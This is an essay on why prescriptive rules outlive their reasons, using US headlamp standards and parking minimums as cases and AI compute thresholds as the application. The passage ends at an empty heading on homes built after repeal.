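# Prescriptive technical rules that outlive their reasons, and the risks for early AI regulation

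## What a prescriptive rule is and how its reason can expire

A prescriptive rule fixes the design, quantity or procedure that people must use. For example, a city may require every new block of flats to have a set number of parking spaces, or a government may tell car makers what shape of headlamp to fit. Lawyers and economists also call such a rule a design standard. Building codes, zoning codes and vehicle regulations contain thousands of these rules, and many stay in force after the circumstances that justified them have gone. Legislators who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem, because several early AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation.

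### Three types of rule

A government that wants drivers to see the road at night can write a prescriptive rule that names the equipment cars must use. The US government did this in the late 1960s. The first version of its lighting standard limited cars to two 7-inch or four 5¾-inch round sealed-beam headlamps, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2007), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US car safety standards. A sealed beam combines lens, reflector and filament in one closed unit.

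The government could instead write a performance-based rule, which sets a result and lets the regulated party choose how to achieve it. Such a rule might require that a driver can see a pedestrian 100 metres ahead on an unlit road, with whatever equipment the car maker prefers. Or it could write a management-based rule, which requires a firm to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling a risk. The car maker would have to list the ways in which its drivers might fail to see at night, choose a remedy for each, test the remedies and keep records for an inspector.

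Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort these types by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Management-based rules govern the firm's planning, prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, govern what it does, and performance-based rules govern the results. In one of their examples, the US Department of Agriculture began in 1996 to require meat and poultry plants to chart every stage of production, find the points where they could stop contamination, and set a limit for each point. Each plant chooses its own limits, so it can revise them when its process changes, without waiting for the department to amend the regulation.

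The line between performance and prescriptive standards blurs in practice. In *Wood v. General Motors Corp* (1988), heard by the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, a woman paralysed in a crash claimed her car was defective because it lacked air bags. She argued in part that a court ruling on a car's design could never conflict with federal standards, because Congress had told the agency that set them to regulate performance only. The Senate report on the law had compared performance standards to a building code that fixes the load a wall must bear and lets the builder choose the materials. The judges accepted the distinction in principle, but said that a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule that cars must have lights.

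Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, reply that this shows some lack of imagination, since an infrared system may one day cost less than lamps. Both remarks can be right at different times. When the rules are drafted, lamps are the only practical way to see in the dark, so the two rules have the same effect. If somebody later invents another way, a car maker under the performance-based rule may use it immediately, while one under the prescriptive rule has to wait for an amendment.

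### Proxies, thresholds and the appeal of numbers

Regulators can rarely measure what they care about when they need to enforce a rule, so they use a proxy that is easy to measure. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a research paper for the UK government, gives the usual example of a 70 mph motorway limit, where the police measure speed because the government wants fewer accidents.

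Performance-based rules need proxies too. NHTSA's *Adaptive Driving Beam Headlamps* (2022) covers headlamps that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. The engineering body SAE International had proposed a test in which no more than 1.8 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) may reach an oncoming driver 30 metres away, and no more than 0.3 lux at 120 metres. These limits are meant to prevent crashes, but NHTSA admits that it is hard to say how much glare adds to the risk of one.

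A threshold is a number above which a duty applies, and any type of rule can have one. US chemical-safety law, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, uses management-based regulation, requiring firms to analyse their own hazards and write their own procedures. But this duty applies only to firms that use more than a specified quantity of a listed chemical. A flexible duty can therefore depend on a rigid number, which can become outdated while the duty still makes sense.

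Regulators like numerical limits because they are easy to check, predictable and hard to dispute. A speed camera can do most of the checking for a speed limit. Drivers know in advance what the limit forbids, whereas a driver told only to drive prudently has to guess how a police officer will later judge their driving. European regulators approve adaptive headlamps partly on the impressions of an engineer who test-drives the car. NHTSA refused to copy that test because US law requires safety standards in objective terms. Montgomery and colleagues suspect that some agencies choose prescriptive rules because they are easier to analyse, monitor and enforce, but they have no data on this.

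This convenience can make an outdated rule harder to notice. A police officer enforcing a 70 mph limit has to establish only whether the car went faster than that. As Decker points out, the officer does not have to consider whether 70 mph was safe on that road in that weather. Thousands of officers can therefore enforce the limit correctly for decades without anyone learning whether it is still a good one.

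### Three ways a rule and its reason come apart

A rule's rationale consists of its purpose and the factual assumptions that link the rule to that purpose. The assumptions can stop being true while the purpose still matters. The purpose of the US lighting standard, quoted in *Wood*, was to provide for signalling and safe driving in darkness, which people still want. The assumption that round sealed beams were the way to achieve this held for a few decades at most.

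People call a rule "outdated" when they may mean any of three things, and it helps to give each a name.

An *unfounded* number never had good evidence behind it, so it had no sound reason that could expire. Parking minimums (zoning rules that set the least number of off-street parking spaces a building must provide) are the standard example. Any exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody could show that a speed limit of 70 mph is right and 69 wrong. A number is unfounded when the people who set it had no good grounds for even the general range it falls in.

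An *outdated* number was based on good evidence, but circumstances later changed. The sealed-beam headlight requirement is an example. Earlier lamps came in separate parts, and opening one to change the bulb let in moisture and dirt, which dimmed the light and shortened the bulb's life. The Autopian's *All Cars In The U.S. Used To Have Round Sealed Beam Headlights* explains that a closed, replaceable unit solved these problems. Manufacturers then developed rectangular units, replaceable bulbs and integral beam headlamps (which combine lens, reflector and light source in one piece, like sealed beams, but are not one of the standardized sealed-beam types), and NHTSA amended the standard to admit each new type. An agency letter, Berndt (1984) in *FMVSS Interpretation*, explains that NHTSA admitted replaceable bulbs because car makers wanted more freedom in designing the front of the car.

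A *repurposed* rule now serves an end other than the stated one. The sealed-beam rule could have been repurposed too. Because every car used the same few units, a driver could fit a 1940s lamp to a 1990s car, and someone might have defended the old rule more for cheap spare parts than for visibility. The new end can also be less creditable. Montgomery and colleagues note that a rule that selects one technology guarantees a market for whoever sells it, whether or not the regulator intended that. Even when the new purpose is a good one, nobody chose the rule's number with that purpose in mind.

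Three questions, asked in order, usually tell the cases apart:

1. What did the drafters know when they set the number? If they had no relevant measurements or experience, and copied or guessed it, the number is unfounded.
2. Would the same reasoning, with today's facts, give roughly the same number? If it would not, the number is outdated.
3. If the rule vanished tomorrow, who would object, and would they appeal to its stated purpose? If the objections are all about something else, somebody has repurposed the rule.

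A rule can fail in more than one way. For example, an unfounded number often gains defenders who have their own purposes for it but publicly cite the original one. Different failures need different remedies. An outdated number needs new data and a new value, whereas an unfounded one may need repeal because there is no earlier reasoning to update. For a repurposed rule, it helps to state the real purpose openly and ask whether another measure would serve it better.

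### Who can change the number

Suppose everyone agrees that a number is wrong. How quickly anyone can correct it depends on the kind of document that contains it.

| Where the number sits | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | A new act, and a place on a crowded agenda |
| Agency regulation | The agency, within the powers the statute gives it | In the US, normally a published proposal, public comment and a final rule that can survive a challenge in court |
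| EU law that allows amendment by delegated act | The European Commission, for non-essential parts of the law | A Commission measure without a new legislative procedure; the Parliament or the Council can block it |
| Guidance | The body that issued it | A new document, which cannot contradict the rule it explains |
| Private technical standard | The committee of the standards body | Agreement among the members; a law that cites an older edition does not change |

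Numbers further down the table are generally quicker to correct and carry less legal force, but headlamps show how rough this pattern is. European regulators allowed adaptive beams in 2006. Toyota asked NHTSA to do the same in March 2013, because manufacturers could not tell whether the US standard already permitted them. SAE published its test in June 2016. Volkswagen asked for a temporary exemption that year and BMW asked for one in 2017, but NHTSA did not decide either request until 2022, when it refused both. NHTSA had the power to amend its own regulation, but it did not propose an amendment until October 2018 or issue the final rule until February 2022, almost nine years after Toyota's petition. In *Adaptive Driving Beam Headlamps* (2024), it denied petitions to reconsider the rule. Procedure does not explain the whole delay, because NHTSA also ran its own track tests and changed the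 proposal after industry comments.

Guidance was faster than amending the rule but more limited. NHTSA answered many questions about the lighting standard by letter, as Berndt did for the lamp maker Hella. Each letter remains the agency's legal opinion unless it contradicts the standard's text or a later letter overturns it. By 2005 there were so many that manufacturers had trouble finding the agency's position on a given point.

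A regulation that cites a particular edition of a private standard keeps that edition in force even after the committee that wrote it revises the text. NHTSA's lighting standard referred to about 35 SAE documents in nearly 100 places. SAE had since replaced many of them with versions that had different requirements, and some of the old editions had become hard to obtain. NHTSA found that some firms seemed to mistake the newest edition for the law. In 2007 the agency copied most of the old requirements into the regulation itself, without changing their substance.

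Congress nearly created the same problem in 2021. It ordered NHTSA to allow adaptive beams and defined them by an SAE document from June 2016, which SAE had already revised in March 2021. But Congress also let the agency adopt later editions. Without that clause, only another act of Congress could have replaced the outdated document in the statute.

### Training compute and FLOP

AI legislators have mostly used one number. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures work done. FLOP per second, which looks almost the same on the page, measures the speed of a chip. The two are related by a simple product:

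$$\text{training compute} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{average FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{seconds of training}$$

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models (models in the most capable class) sets one of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The smaller is ten trillion trillion operations, and the larger is ten times that. A single chip averaging $10^{15}$ operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need some 317 years to reach $10^{25}$. Ten thousand of them would reach it in under 12 days, and $10^{26}$ in about 116. Real training runs take longer, because chips average well below their peak.

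A developer can work out this product before training starts, so it has the same advantages as a speed limit. It is also a proxy in the same way, since legislators care about what a model can do and how much harm it might cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to provide for changing the value and, if necessary, replacing the metric, for example with a count of users. Replacing the metric requires a broader legal power, because an agency that may only move $10^{25}$ up or down cannot start counting users instead, even if the FLOP count has become a poor guide to danger.

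## How parking requirements got their numbers and spread between cities

American cities at first restricted parking. Detroit limited how long a car could stand at the kerb in 1915, and Boston did the same in 1920 (Weinberger, Kaehny and Rufo, *U.S. Parking Policies*, 2010). Sacramento's first known parking rule, from 1922, banned private garages for more than four cars in residential zones. By 1950 the city instead required parking spaces with most new buildings (Dodge, *History of Sacramento's Parking Mandates*, a city planner's memo, 2023).

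In August 1923, Columbus, Ohio, adopted what writers usually call the first parking requirement, which made the builders of apartment houses provide off-street parking. The evidence that it was the first is a postal survey of the 1,060 US cities with at least 10,000 people, described in *Zoning Applied to Parking* (LeCraw and Smith, 1947). Of the 586 cities that replied, 70 had zoning rules on off-street parking or loading, and the Columbus rule was the oldest. A city that did not reply could have had an older one. Later writers dropped this qualification. In *The Practice of Parking Requirements* (2006), for example, Donald Shoup, a planning professor in Los Angeles who was the leading critic of these rules, calls Columbus the first US city with a parking requirement.

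*The Columbus Zone Plan* (Whitten and Shaw, 1923), written by consultants while the city was drafting its zoning code, describes a hypothetical apartment district whose residents need somewhere to keep their cars. A speculative builder puts a public garage on a vacant lot, the noise and traffic drive the neighbouring tenants away, and the landlords lose money. If each apartment house had to store its own cars, there would be little demand for such a garage.

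Fresno, California, extended the idea beyond housing in 1939 by requiring hotels and hospitals to provide one parking space for every three guest rooms. By the 1940s the main worry was the decline of city centres. LeCraw and Smith feared that drivers who could not park downtown would shop elsewhere, and cited Baltimore, where taxable values downtown had fallen by 30 per cent in ten years. They favoured zoning because it treated every builder alike. Some cities required only "adequate" space, which let officials judge each case on its merits but also, LeCraw and Smith noted, let them favour their friends.

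### The early numbers and their spread

Some of the early numbers had a sensible basis, since housing requirements roughly followed car ownership. Of the 60 cities that regulated apartment parking in 1946, 37 required one space per dwelling. The weaker requirements were mostly in the East, which had one vehicle for every four to six people, while parts of the West had one for every two.

The numbers for other buildings are harder to explain. Requirements for theatres ranged from one space per four seats to one per twelve. Los Angeles, with 1.8 million people, and New Castle, Indiana, with 17,000, both required one space per ten seats. Four of the twelve cities that regulated hospitals required one space per three rooms, the same as the most common rule for hotels, although hospitals also have nurses working shifts and people visiting patients.

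Parking requirements spread quickly after the war. The American Society of Planning Officials' *Municipal Provision of Parking Facilities* (1952) put the number of passenger cars at 44 million, up from 26 million in 1945. A follow-up study found 203 cities with parking requirements by 1951, and most major cities had them by the late 1950s, according to McCormack's *Parking Balance Between Parking Demand and Public Policy* (1990). Nearly every US city of more than 25,000 people had them by 1969, according to *Zoning for Parking as Policy Process* (2004).

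Federal advice encouraged the trend. In 1956 the Bureau of Public Roads published an influential pamphlet that, according to Weinberger and colleagues, assumed the car was the best way to make every trip. Planners who accepted this counted every visitor as a driver and expected parking to be free. By the time Ornstein (1966) reviewed zoning codes for other planners in *Parking in Residential Areas*, almost everyone already required some parking, and the open question was how much.

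The lists of regulated buildings grew too. A 1964 survey of 20 cities found codes with up to 29 categories of building, and a 1971 report found up to 83. In slides for a talk, published by Fairfax County, Virginia, Shoup mentions a later survey that covered 660 land uses. His examples include one space per ten nuns at a nunnery and one per 2,500 gallons of water at a swimming pool.

### How a planner arrived at a number

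A planner writing a requirement followed a short routine, which Weinberger and colleagues take from Shoup's work:

1. Name the land use, such as "fast-food restaurant" or "bowling alley".
2. Choose something to count. Planners usually chose floor area, because it appears on the building plans and seldom changes. The number of employees might say more about parking, but McCormack advised against it because it is hard to forecast and changes easily over time.
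3. Decide how many spaces to require for each unit of floor area.

If a city requires 10 spaces per 1,000 square feet (93 square metres), a 3,000-square-foot restaurant must have 30. Only step 3 depends on knowing how many people will drive to the building, and planners had little training in estimating this. Shoup (1999) found in *The Trouble With Minimum Parking Requirements* that the leading textbooks on urban transport planning did not mention parking requirements.

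In 1996 the planning researcher Richard Willson published a survey of planning directors in 144 cities. The two methods they cited most often for setting parking requirements were looking at what nearby cities required and consulting the handbooks of the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a professional body.

Planners had known for decades that copying other cities' parking requirements was unreliable. Shoup quotes a 1971 report by the Planning Advisory Service, which publishes research for local planning offices. According to the report, planners assume that other cities must know what they are doing, and so choose a figure close to the average. The report warned that this may be only "a repetition of someone else's mistakes". It also explained that planners copy because they have to give the planning commission a number by its next meeting and cannot answer that nobody knows.

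Averaging other towns' parking requirements can make a guess look like evidence. If ten towns copied their restaurant rule from the same neighbour, a planner who averages the ten codes only gets back that neighbour's number, which may have been a guess.

Matching numbers in different cities' parking rules sometimes suggest copying. By 1947 Los Angeles required shops larger than 7,500 square feet to provide one parking space per 1,000 square feet. Sacramento's 1950 ordinance exempted shops and offices up to 7,500 square feet and required larger offices to provide one space per 1,000 square feet. The two cities are unlikely to have chosen 7,500 independently, so Sacramento probably took it from Los Angeles, or both took it from a common model.

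Even so, codes did not converge. Shoup reports in the American Planning Association's *Parking Reform* (2020) that the minimum number of parking spaces Los Angeles requires for a downtown concert hall is 50 times the maximum San Francisco allows. Some differences reflect residents' preferences, since people may dislike the look of parked cars whatever the demand for parking. Ornstein found that residential requirements rested mostly on such community preferences and often seemed arbitrary to outsiders.

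### What the engineers' handbook measured

The ITE handbook, *Parking Generation*, looked more scientific than a neighbouring city's zoning code. For each land use it listed a "parking generation rate", which was an average across sites of that type. Engineers counted the parked cars at each site at the busiest time and usually divided the count by the floor area.

Shoup found that half of the 101 rates in the 1987 edition were based on four or fewer surveys, and 22 per cent on a single one. A single survey describes one car park, which may have been unusual.

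The entry for fast-food restaurants with drive-in windows covered 18 sites, more than most entries. Peak parking ranged from 3.55 to 15.92 cars per 1,000 square feet across the sites, and the handbook gave the average as 9.95.

It also printed a statistic that should have made readers cautious. R-squared measures how much better you can predict one quantity if you know another. Here the question is how much the floor area of a restaurant helps to predict its peak number of parked cars:

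$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

In this formula $y_i$ is the number of cars at restaurant $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the number that a straight line fitted to the data predicts from its floor area, and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all the restaurants. R-squared would be 1 if floor area predicted the cars perfectly and 0 if it didn't help at all. For fast food it was 0.038. If guessing the average were typically off by 20 cars, a prediction that also used floor area would typically be off by about 19.6.

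These data gave no good reason to tie the parking requirement to floor area. The low R-squared does not rule out that bigger restaurants need more parking, because floor area could explain little of the difference in parking use if the 18 restaurants were all about the same size. The rule also has odd results, such as requiring an owner who adds a 500-square-foot storeroom to add five parking spaces.

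The decimals are misleading as well. Writing 9.95 implies that the answer is not 9.9 or 10. If the 18 sites were a random sample with a roughly bell-shaped spread, the range alone would suggest that the true average could be anywhere between about 8 and 12. They were not a random sample, so even this estimate is too precise. Slides that Fairfax County published illustrate the problem with a question about the distance from San Diego to San Francisco, which is 460 miles. The answer "between 400 and 500 miles" is vague but correct, while "632.125 miles" is precise but wrong.

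The figure of 632.125 is a joke about ITE's companion handbook, *Trip Generation*, which gave exactly that number of daily vehicle trips per 1,000 square feet of fast-food restaurant, based on eight sites that ranged from 284 to 1,359.5. Shoup also checked the two handbooks against each other by dividing daily round trips by parking spaces, which gives the number of cars that use each space in a day. The results were implausible. Tennis clubs had 23 cars per space, or about one an hour, day and night, and convenience markets had 315, or about one every four and a half minutes.

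When Shoup wrote, the median requirement for fast-food restaurants in US cities was 10 spaces per 1,000 square feet. He takes its closeness to the handbook's figure of 9.95 as a sign that cities had adopted that figure. This is plausible but not certain, because planners could have reached a round number like ten in other ways. LeCraw and Smith mention that forty years before the 1987 handbook, Wichita, Kansas, was considering the same ratio, one space per 100 square feet, but only for the dining area.

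### Shoup's loop, followed through one restaurant

The handbook's main problem was where the engineers did their surveys, and more surveys would not have solved it. ITE said that most of its data came from suburban developments with little or no public transport, and that the ideal site had ample, convenient parking that only its own visitors could use. Shoup points out that Americans park free on 99 per cent of their car trips, so parking was probably free at most of the survey sites.

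The number of cars that come to a restaurant depends on what parking costs. The engineers measured how many came when parking was free, and planners then required builders to provide that many spaces everywhere, including places where drivers might have paid, walked or taken a bus. With that many spaces available, hardly anyone can charge for parking.

Shoup describes this as a process of five steps. Imagine a woman who wants to open a fast-food restaurant of 3,000 square feet:

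1. Engineers count cars at 18 existing restaurants with free parking, and ITE prints a rate of 9.95 per 1,000 square feet.
2. Her city rounds this to 10, so she must build 30 spaces. A space takes up about 330 square feet once the driving lanes are included, so her car park covers 9,900 square feet, more than three times the area of the restaurant. Suppose that no more than 18 cars ever come at once, which is well within the range that the engineers found. Twelve spaces are always empty, and she cannot charge for the others, because every business nearby has had to build spare spaces too.
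3. Engineers count the traffic at restaurants like hers. At the handbook's rate, about 1,900 vehicles drive in or out each day.
4. Transport planners design the road outside to carry that traffic.
5. City planners limit how much anyone may build nearby, so that new buildings do not generate more traffic than the road can carry.

The homes and offices around her are then further apart, so fewer of her customers can walk. The later version on Fairfax County's slides adds this as a sixth step, in which low density increases driving and the demand for parking. The next surveyor counts the cars that drivers have left in a free car park, and the figure goes into a new edition.

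The loop works only if the requirement exceeds what the owner would have built anyway. McCormack notes that developers often provide more parking than the code requires, and that their lenders usually set their own minimum. When developers would have built enough parking anyway, the requirement has no effect, and parking is free for other reasons. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from cities that have repealed their requirements.

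The slides' claim that the maximum observed demand becomes the minimum supply is also overstated. Cities that required 10 spaces for fast food were using the average of the sites' peaks, well below the 15.92 at the busiest site. Requirements also haven't climbed without limit, as they might if each survey pushed up the next requirement. According to *Zoning for Parking as Policy Process*, parking standards rose much more slowly than car ownership over about 50 years. The free-parking assumption can distort where people build and how they travel even if it doesn't raise requirements each time.

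### The engineers' side

ITE stated in its 1987 handbook that its survey sites were mostly suburban and that the aim of a survey was to count the vehicles parked at peak demand. Planners turned these suburban counts into requirements for builders and applied them to downtown streets with buses. ITE made the mistake easier by printing its figures to two decimal places. It also left out, as Shoup complains, where the surveys took place and how long the peak lasted.

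Planners also had few alternatives, since no one else published systematic data on parking demand by land use. The advice they received was often better than what they did. McCormack told cities to accept that a car park might overflow on a few days a year, to allow for nearby rail stations, and not to rely too heavily on studies from places unlike their own.

She also suggested letting neighbouring buildings share their parking. LeCraw and Smith had observed in 1947 that theatres fill up after the shops close, so the two could use the same spaces. A survey limited to sites with exclusive parking cannot show how many spaces sharing would save.

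The round number for restaurants lasted well into this century. *Beyond Supply Demand*, a 2013 article in the trade magazine *The Parking Professional*, questioned why planners should give every restaurant 10 spaces per 1,000 square feet when a four-star steakhouse and a taco stand draw different customers.

ITE's president went further in *Rethinking Parking Minimums* (Belmore, 2019), a column in the institute's journal, and recommended that cities eliminate the requirements altogether. He complained that they produce too much parking and that a small restaurant could need a parking area ten times the size of its building. He also announced a fifth edition of *Parking Generation*, with newer and more extensive data and separate figures for rural, suburban and downtown sites. Separate figures help with the complaint that the old counts came from suburbs, but they do not by themselves show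 how demand would change if drivers had to pay for parking.

Improving the handbook does not change the parking codes that cities have already written. *Can You Guess the AI-Generated Parking Mandate?* (Gould, 2025) reports that city staff in the Pacific Northwest enforce decades-old rules, often with no surviving explanation of the original number. Gould works for the Sightline Institute, a think tank that has helped cities cut these rules. Sightline's research in Washington state found that one town could require nine or even twelve times as many spaces as another for the same type of building.

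Sightline asked ChatGPT to write parking requirements for several kinds of building, without giving it any of the institute's research. Gould's team edited the real and artificial rules into the same style and invited readers to pick out the artificial one in each of five rounds. This was a game, not an experiment, so it does not measure how often people fail to tell real rules from artificial ones. ChatGPT had probably learned from real zoning codes, in which case it was doing roughly what planners do when they look at neighbouring cities' codes. Gould concludes that neither a chatbot nor anyone else knows how many spaces a coffee shop in Tumwater, Washington, will need in 2040.

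## What parking requirements cost, and what happened where they were repealed

Columbus, Ohio, whose 1923 rule may have been the first parking requirement, later required more parking. A 2,500-square-foot restaurant there needed nine spaces in 1954 and 34 by 2022, according to Stateline's *To promote more housing, cities and states target parking minimums* (2026). Those 34 spaces cover more than four times the restaurant's area. Drivers rarely pay to use such spaces, so other people must bear the cost through rents, prices or land values.

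### The cost of a required space

Shoup worked out the cost for an office building in Los Angeles. The most common requirement for offices was four spaces per 1,000 square feet, and a space in an above-ground parking structure often cost about $10,000. Four spaces therefore cost $40,000, or $40 for each square foot of offices. The offices themselves cost about $150 per square foot, so the parking added 27 per cent. With underground spaces at $25,000 each, it added $100 per square foot, or 67 per cent. The general formula is:

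$$\text{cost increase} = \frac{\text{spaces per 1,000 sq ft} \times \text{cost per space}}{1{,}000 \times \text{building cost per sq ft}}$$

Both costs have risen since 1999. *No Such Thing as Free Parking* (Schwartz, 2026) used a construction consultancy's 2025 estimates for 17 US cities, which averaged $52,000 for an above-ground space and $73,000 for an underground one, excluding land, design fees and permits. Other estimates are lower. The engineering firm WGI put the median above-ground space at $33,300 in 2026, according to Building Design+Construction's *Parking structure construction cost up 6% in 2026*. The table repeats Shoup's calculation with Schwartz's figures for Los Angeles and then with WGI's median.

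| | Shoup, 1999 | Schwartz, Los Angeles, 2025 | WGI median, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One above-ground space | $10,000 | $44,550 | $33,300 |
| Parking per sq ft of offices, at four spaces per 1,000 sq ft | $40 | $178 | $133 |
| Offices per sq ft | $150 | $255 | $255 (Schwartz's figure) |
| Cost increase | 27% | 70% | 52% |

Underground parking at 2025 prices would roughly double the cost of the building. Some of the rise from 27 to 70 per cent may come from the change of source, because Shoup's $10,000 was a round figure. Schwartz also compared the consultancy's 2012 and 2025 estimates and found that the cost of a space had risen by about half after inflation.

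Los Angeles now requires only two spaces per 1,000 square feet of offices, which lowers the increase to 35 per cent. Across seven cities with requirements simple enough to analyse, Schwartz found that above-ground parking added 47 per cent on average, ranging from 19 per cent in Seattle, which required one space, to 79 per cent in Miami, which required three.

Schwartz describes these figures as maximums, because most office buildings would have some parking even without a rule. Suppose a developer in Los Angeles faces the four-space rule but would have built three spaces anyway. The rule then adds one space, and the increase is about 17 per cent. If she would have built four, the rule costs her nothing.

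So the cost depends on how often a requirement binds, that is, forces a builder to provide more spaces than she would have chosen. The UCLA Center for Parking Policy's *The Impacts of Minimum Parking Requirements* (2026) reviews the research. Its three authors favour repeal, and two of them wrote several of the studies they review, but they also report the results that count against it.

Cutter and Franco (2012) compared the parking at commercial buildings in Los Angeles County with the legal minimum. About 65 per cent of office developments had no more than the code required. This suggests that the minimum made owners build more parking than they wanted, but doesn't prove it, since some may have wanted exactly that number of spaces. They also modelled what a space cost and what it added to a property's sale price. By that test, the requirement was binding for about 98 per cent of service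 businesses but only 19 per cent of shopping properties, whose owners mostly wanted plenty of parking anyway.

### Fewer homes, larger homes and empty buildings

Underground parking is built in whole levels, so a few required spaces can have a large effect on a building. *Parking Requirements Drive Up Housing Costs* (Schwartz 2026) retells Shoup's example of a Los Angeles developer who had permission for eight apartments. At 2.25 spaces each, they needed 18 spaces, but one underground level held 16. The developer built seven apartments, which needed 15.75 spaces, and avoided digging a second level for two more cars.

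Parking requirements also favour large apartments, because most cities set them per home. A studio and a three-bedroom apartment may each need one space, which is a much larger share of the studio's cost. In Schwartz's seven-city estimates, underground parking added 39 per cent to the cost of building a 450-square-foot studio and 20 per cent to that of a two-bedroom apartment.

Those figures are calculations. The only known study of what happened when a city introduced a requirement is from Oakland, California, which began to require one space per apartment in 1961. Builders had previously provided about 0.6. Bertha (1964), as the UCLA Center for Parking Policy reports, compared apartment buildings from before and after the change:

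- The construction cost per apartment rose by 18 per cent.
- The median number of apartments in a development fell by 36 per cent, although the zoning still allowed higher densities.
- The median lot grew by 15 per cent, as builders passed over small lots.
- Land values fell by 33 per cent.

A before-and-after comparison in one city cannot separate the rule's effect from those of other changes in the housing market at the time. But the results are consistent with each other, since land is worth less to a builder who can put fewer homes on it.

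Parking requirements can also keep new businesses out of old buildings, which often have no room for more cars. Shoup describes an empty furniture shop that had met its requirement of one space per 1,000 square feet. A bicycle shop needed three per 1,000, so it could not move in. If the building had 5,000 square feet, the new tenant would have had to add ten spaces.

People without cars also pay for parking when it comes with the home. Using a national housing survey, Gabbe and Pierce (2017) found that about seven in ten US households without a car had a parking space included with their home. Renters with a garage space included paid about 17 per cent more, or $204 a month in 2025 dollars. Part of that difference may not be due to the parking, because buildings with garages may be better in ways the survey does not record.

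Free parking also leads people to own more cars, as Shoup's account of the loop between surveys and requirements assumes. This is hard to test because car owners look for homes with parking. Millard-Ball and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem by studying San Francisco's affordable-housing lottery, whose winners usually accept whatever apartment they are offered and so are assigned to buildings more or less by chance. In buildings with no parking, 38 per cent of households had a car, compared with more than 81 per cent in buildings with at least one space per apartment. This is some of the best evidence that parking itself causes people to own cars.

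### Parking built after repeal

When a city repeals its parking requirement, researchers can see how many spaces builders choose to provide. More cities are repealing theirs. In November 2026 Boston's council voted to end parking requirements for housing, although the Zoning Commission still had to approve the change (Planetizen, *Boston City Council votes to no longer mandate parking in residential developments*, 2026).

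Researchers usually count the spaces in new buildings and compare the total with what the old code would have required. The UCLA Center for Parking Policy found such results for 12 places. Builders provided fewer spaces than the old minimum in nine and more in three. The table shows eight of the 12.

| Place | Where the repeal applied | New parking compared with the old minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | Central business district | 75% less (eight buildings in eight years) |
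| San Francisco | Whole city | 70% less |
| Champaign, Illinois | Downtown and university district | 54% less |
| London | Whole city | 48% less |
| Seattle | Urban centres and areas near transit | 40% less |
| Buffalo | Whole city | 21% less |
| Grand Rapids, Michigan | Central business district | 23% more |
| Washington, D.C. | Central business district | 139% more |

Washington's old minimum was very low, in some cases one space for every four homes, and most developers thought their tenants would want more.

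Buffalo dropped its parking requirements in 2017. Hess and Rehler (2021) examined projects from April 2017 to April 2019. About 47 per cent of the developments had fewer spaces than the old code required, and 17 per cent had none. Nearly all of the decline came from 14 sites that combined homes and shops, which can share spaces. Building Design+Construction reports that these sites had 53 per cent fewer spaces than the old rules required, and four of them added no parking. Projects with only homes exceeded the old minimum on average, and the four purely commercial ones exceeded it by 64 per cent.

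*What happens when there are fewer spaces to park?* (University at Buffalo, 2025) cites a study that found that the old code would have prohibited almost 70 per cent of the homes that developers added in the city after 2017. Most residential projects exceeded the old minimum, but both findings can be true if the projects with little parking contained most of the homes. One of those projects, a block with a small grocery shop near two rail stops, had 201 affordable apartments.

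**Seattle** has the largest sample. Gabbe, Pierce and Clowers (2020) studied 868 residential developments, of which 570 faced no parking requirement and the rest faced a reduced one. Builders provided 40 per cent less parking than the old code required, and 30 per cent of the developments had no parking. Of the 168 developments that still had to provide one space per home, 68 per cent provided exactly that and the rest provided less. Gabbe and colleagues estimate that builders saved $537 million in construction costs over five years. The number of spaces was observed, but the savings depend on what builders would have done under the old rules.

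Champaign, a small university city, ended its parking requirements for housing in two districts. Sohoni and Lee (2024) studied 43 new developments there and found that 84 per cent had less parking than the old code required. Many tenants rented spaces in existing garages that had spare room. Sales of long-term permits for public garages rose by 39 per cent, but did not rise in neighbouring Urbana, which kept its requirements.

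These percentages probably overstate the effect of repeal, because many cities had already let individual builders provide less parking than the code required. Two studies deal with this better. Li and Guo (2014) matched new developments in London with comparable ones from before the reform and found 67 per cent fewer spaces in inner London and 32 per cent fewer in outer London. *Parking the Minimum Parking Requirement* (Sohoni and Lee, 2025), a quasi-experimental study of nine US cities, found that parking reductions in the cores of San Francisco and Buffalo were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as elsewhere in those cities.

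Developers and their lenders often want parking even where cities don't require it, as McCormack noted, and some people object that this makes repeal pointless. Lenders in Atlanta required parking near rail stations after the city stopped requiring it, and commercial developers there built 5 per cent more than the old minimum. National chains have their own parking standards. In Denver, builders of 119 projects that faced no requirement in 2020–22 still provided an average of 0.86 spaces per home. These examples also counter the fear that repeal would leave cities without parking. Schwartz (2026), in *What Happens When Cities Eliminate Minimum Parking Requirements?*, finds that developers decide project by project, and mostly build much less parking where residents drive less or can park nearby.

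Another objection is that cars will spill onto the streets. The requirements were meant to prevent this, and the UCLA Center for Parking Policy accepts that they often do. In the San Francisco lottery, more than a third of the households in buildings without parking owned a car, which they had to park elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the neighbourhood. In Davis, California, drivers filled only 29 per cent of residential kerb spaces at the busiest time of night. Driveways also reduce kerb parking. In San Francisco's Mission District, they had removed 356 of 878 kerb spaces, in a neighbourhood with 883 registered cars. Most of the repeal studies count spaces in new buildings, not cars on the surrounding streets, so they provide little evidence about spillover. Shoup proposes charging enough for kerb parking to keep some spaces vacant.

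### Homes built after repeal

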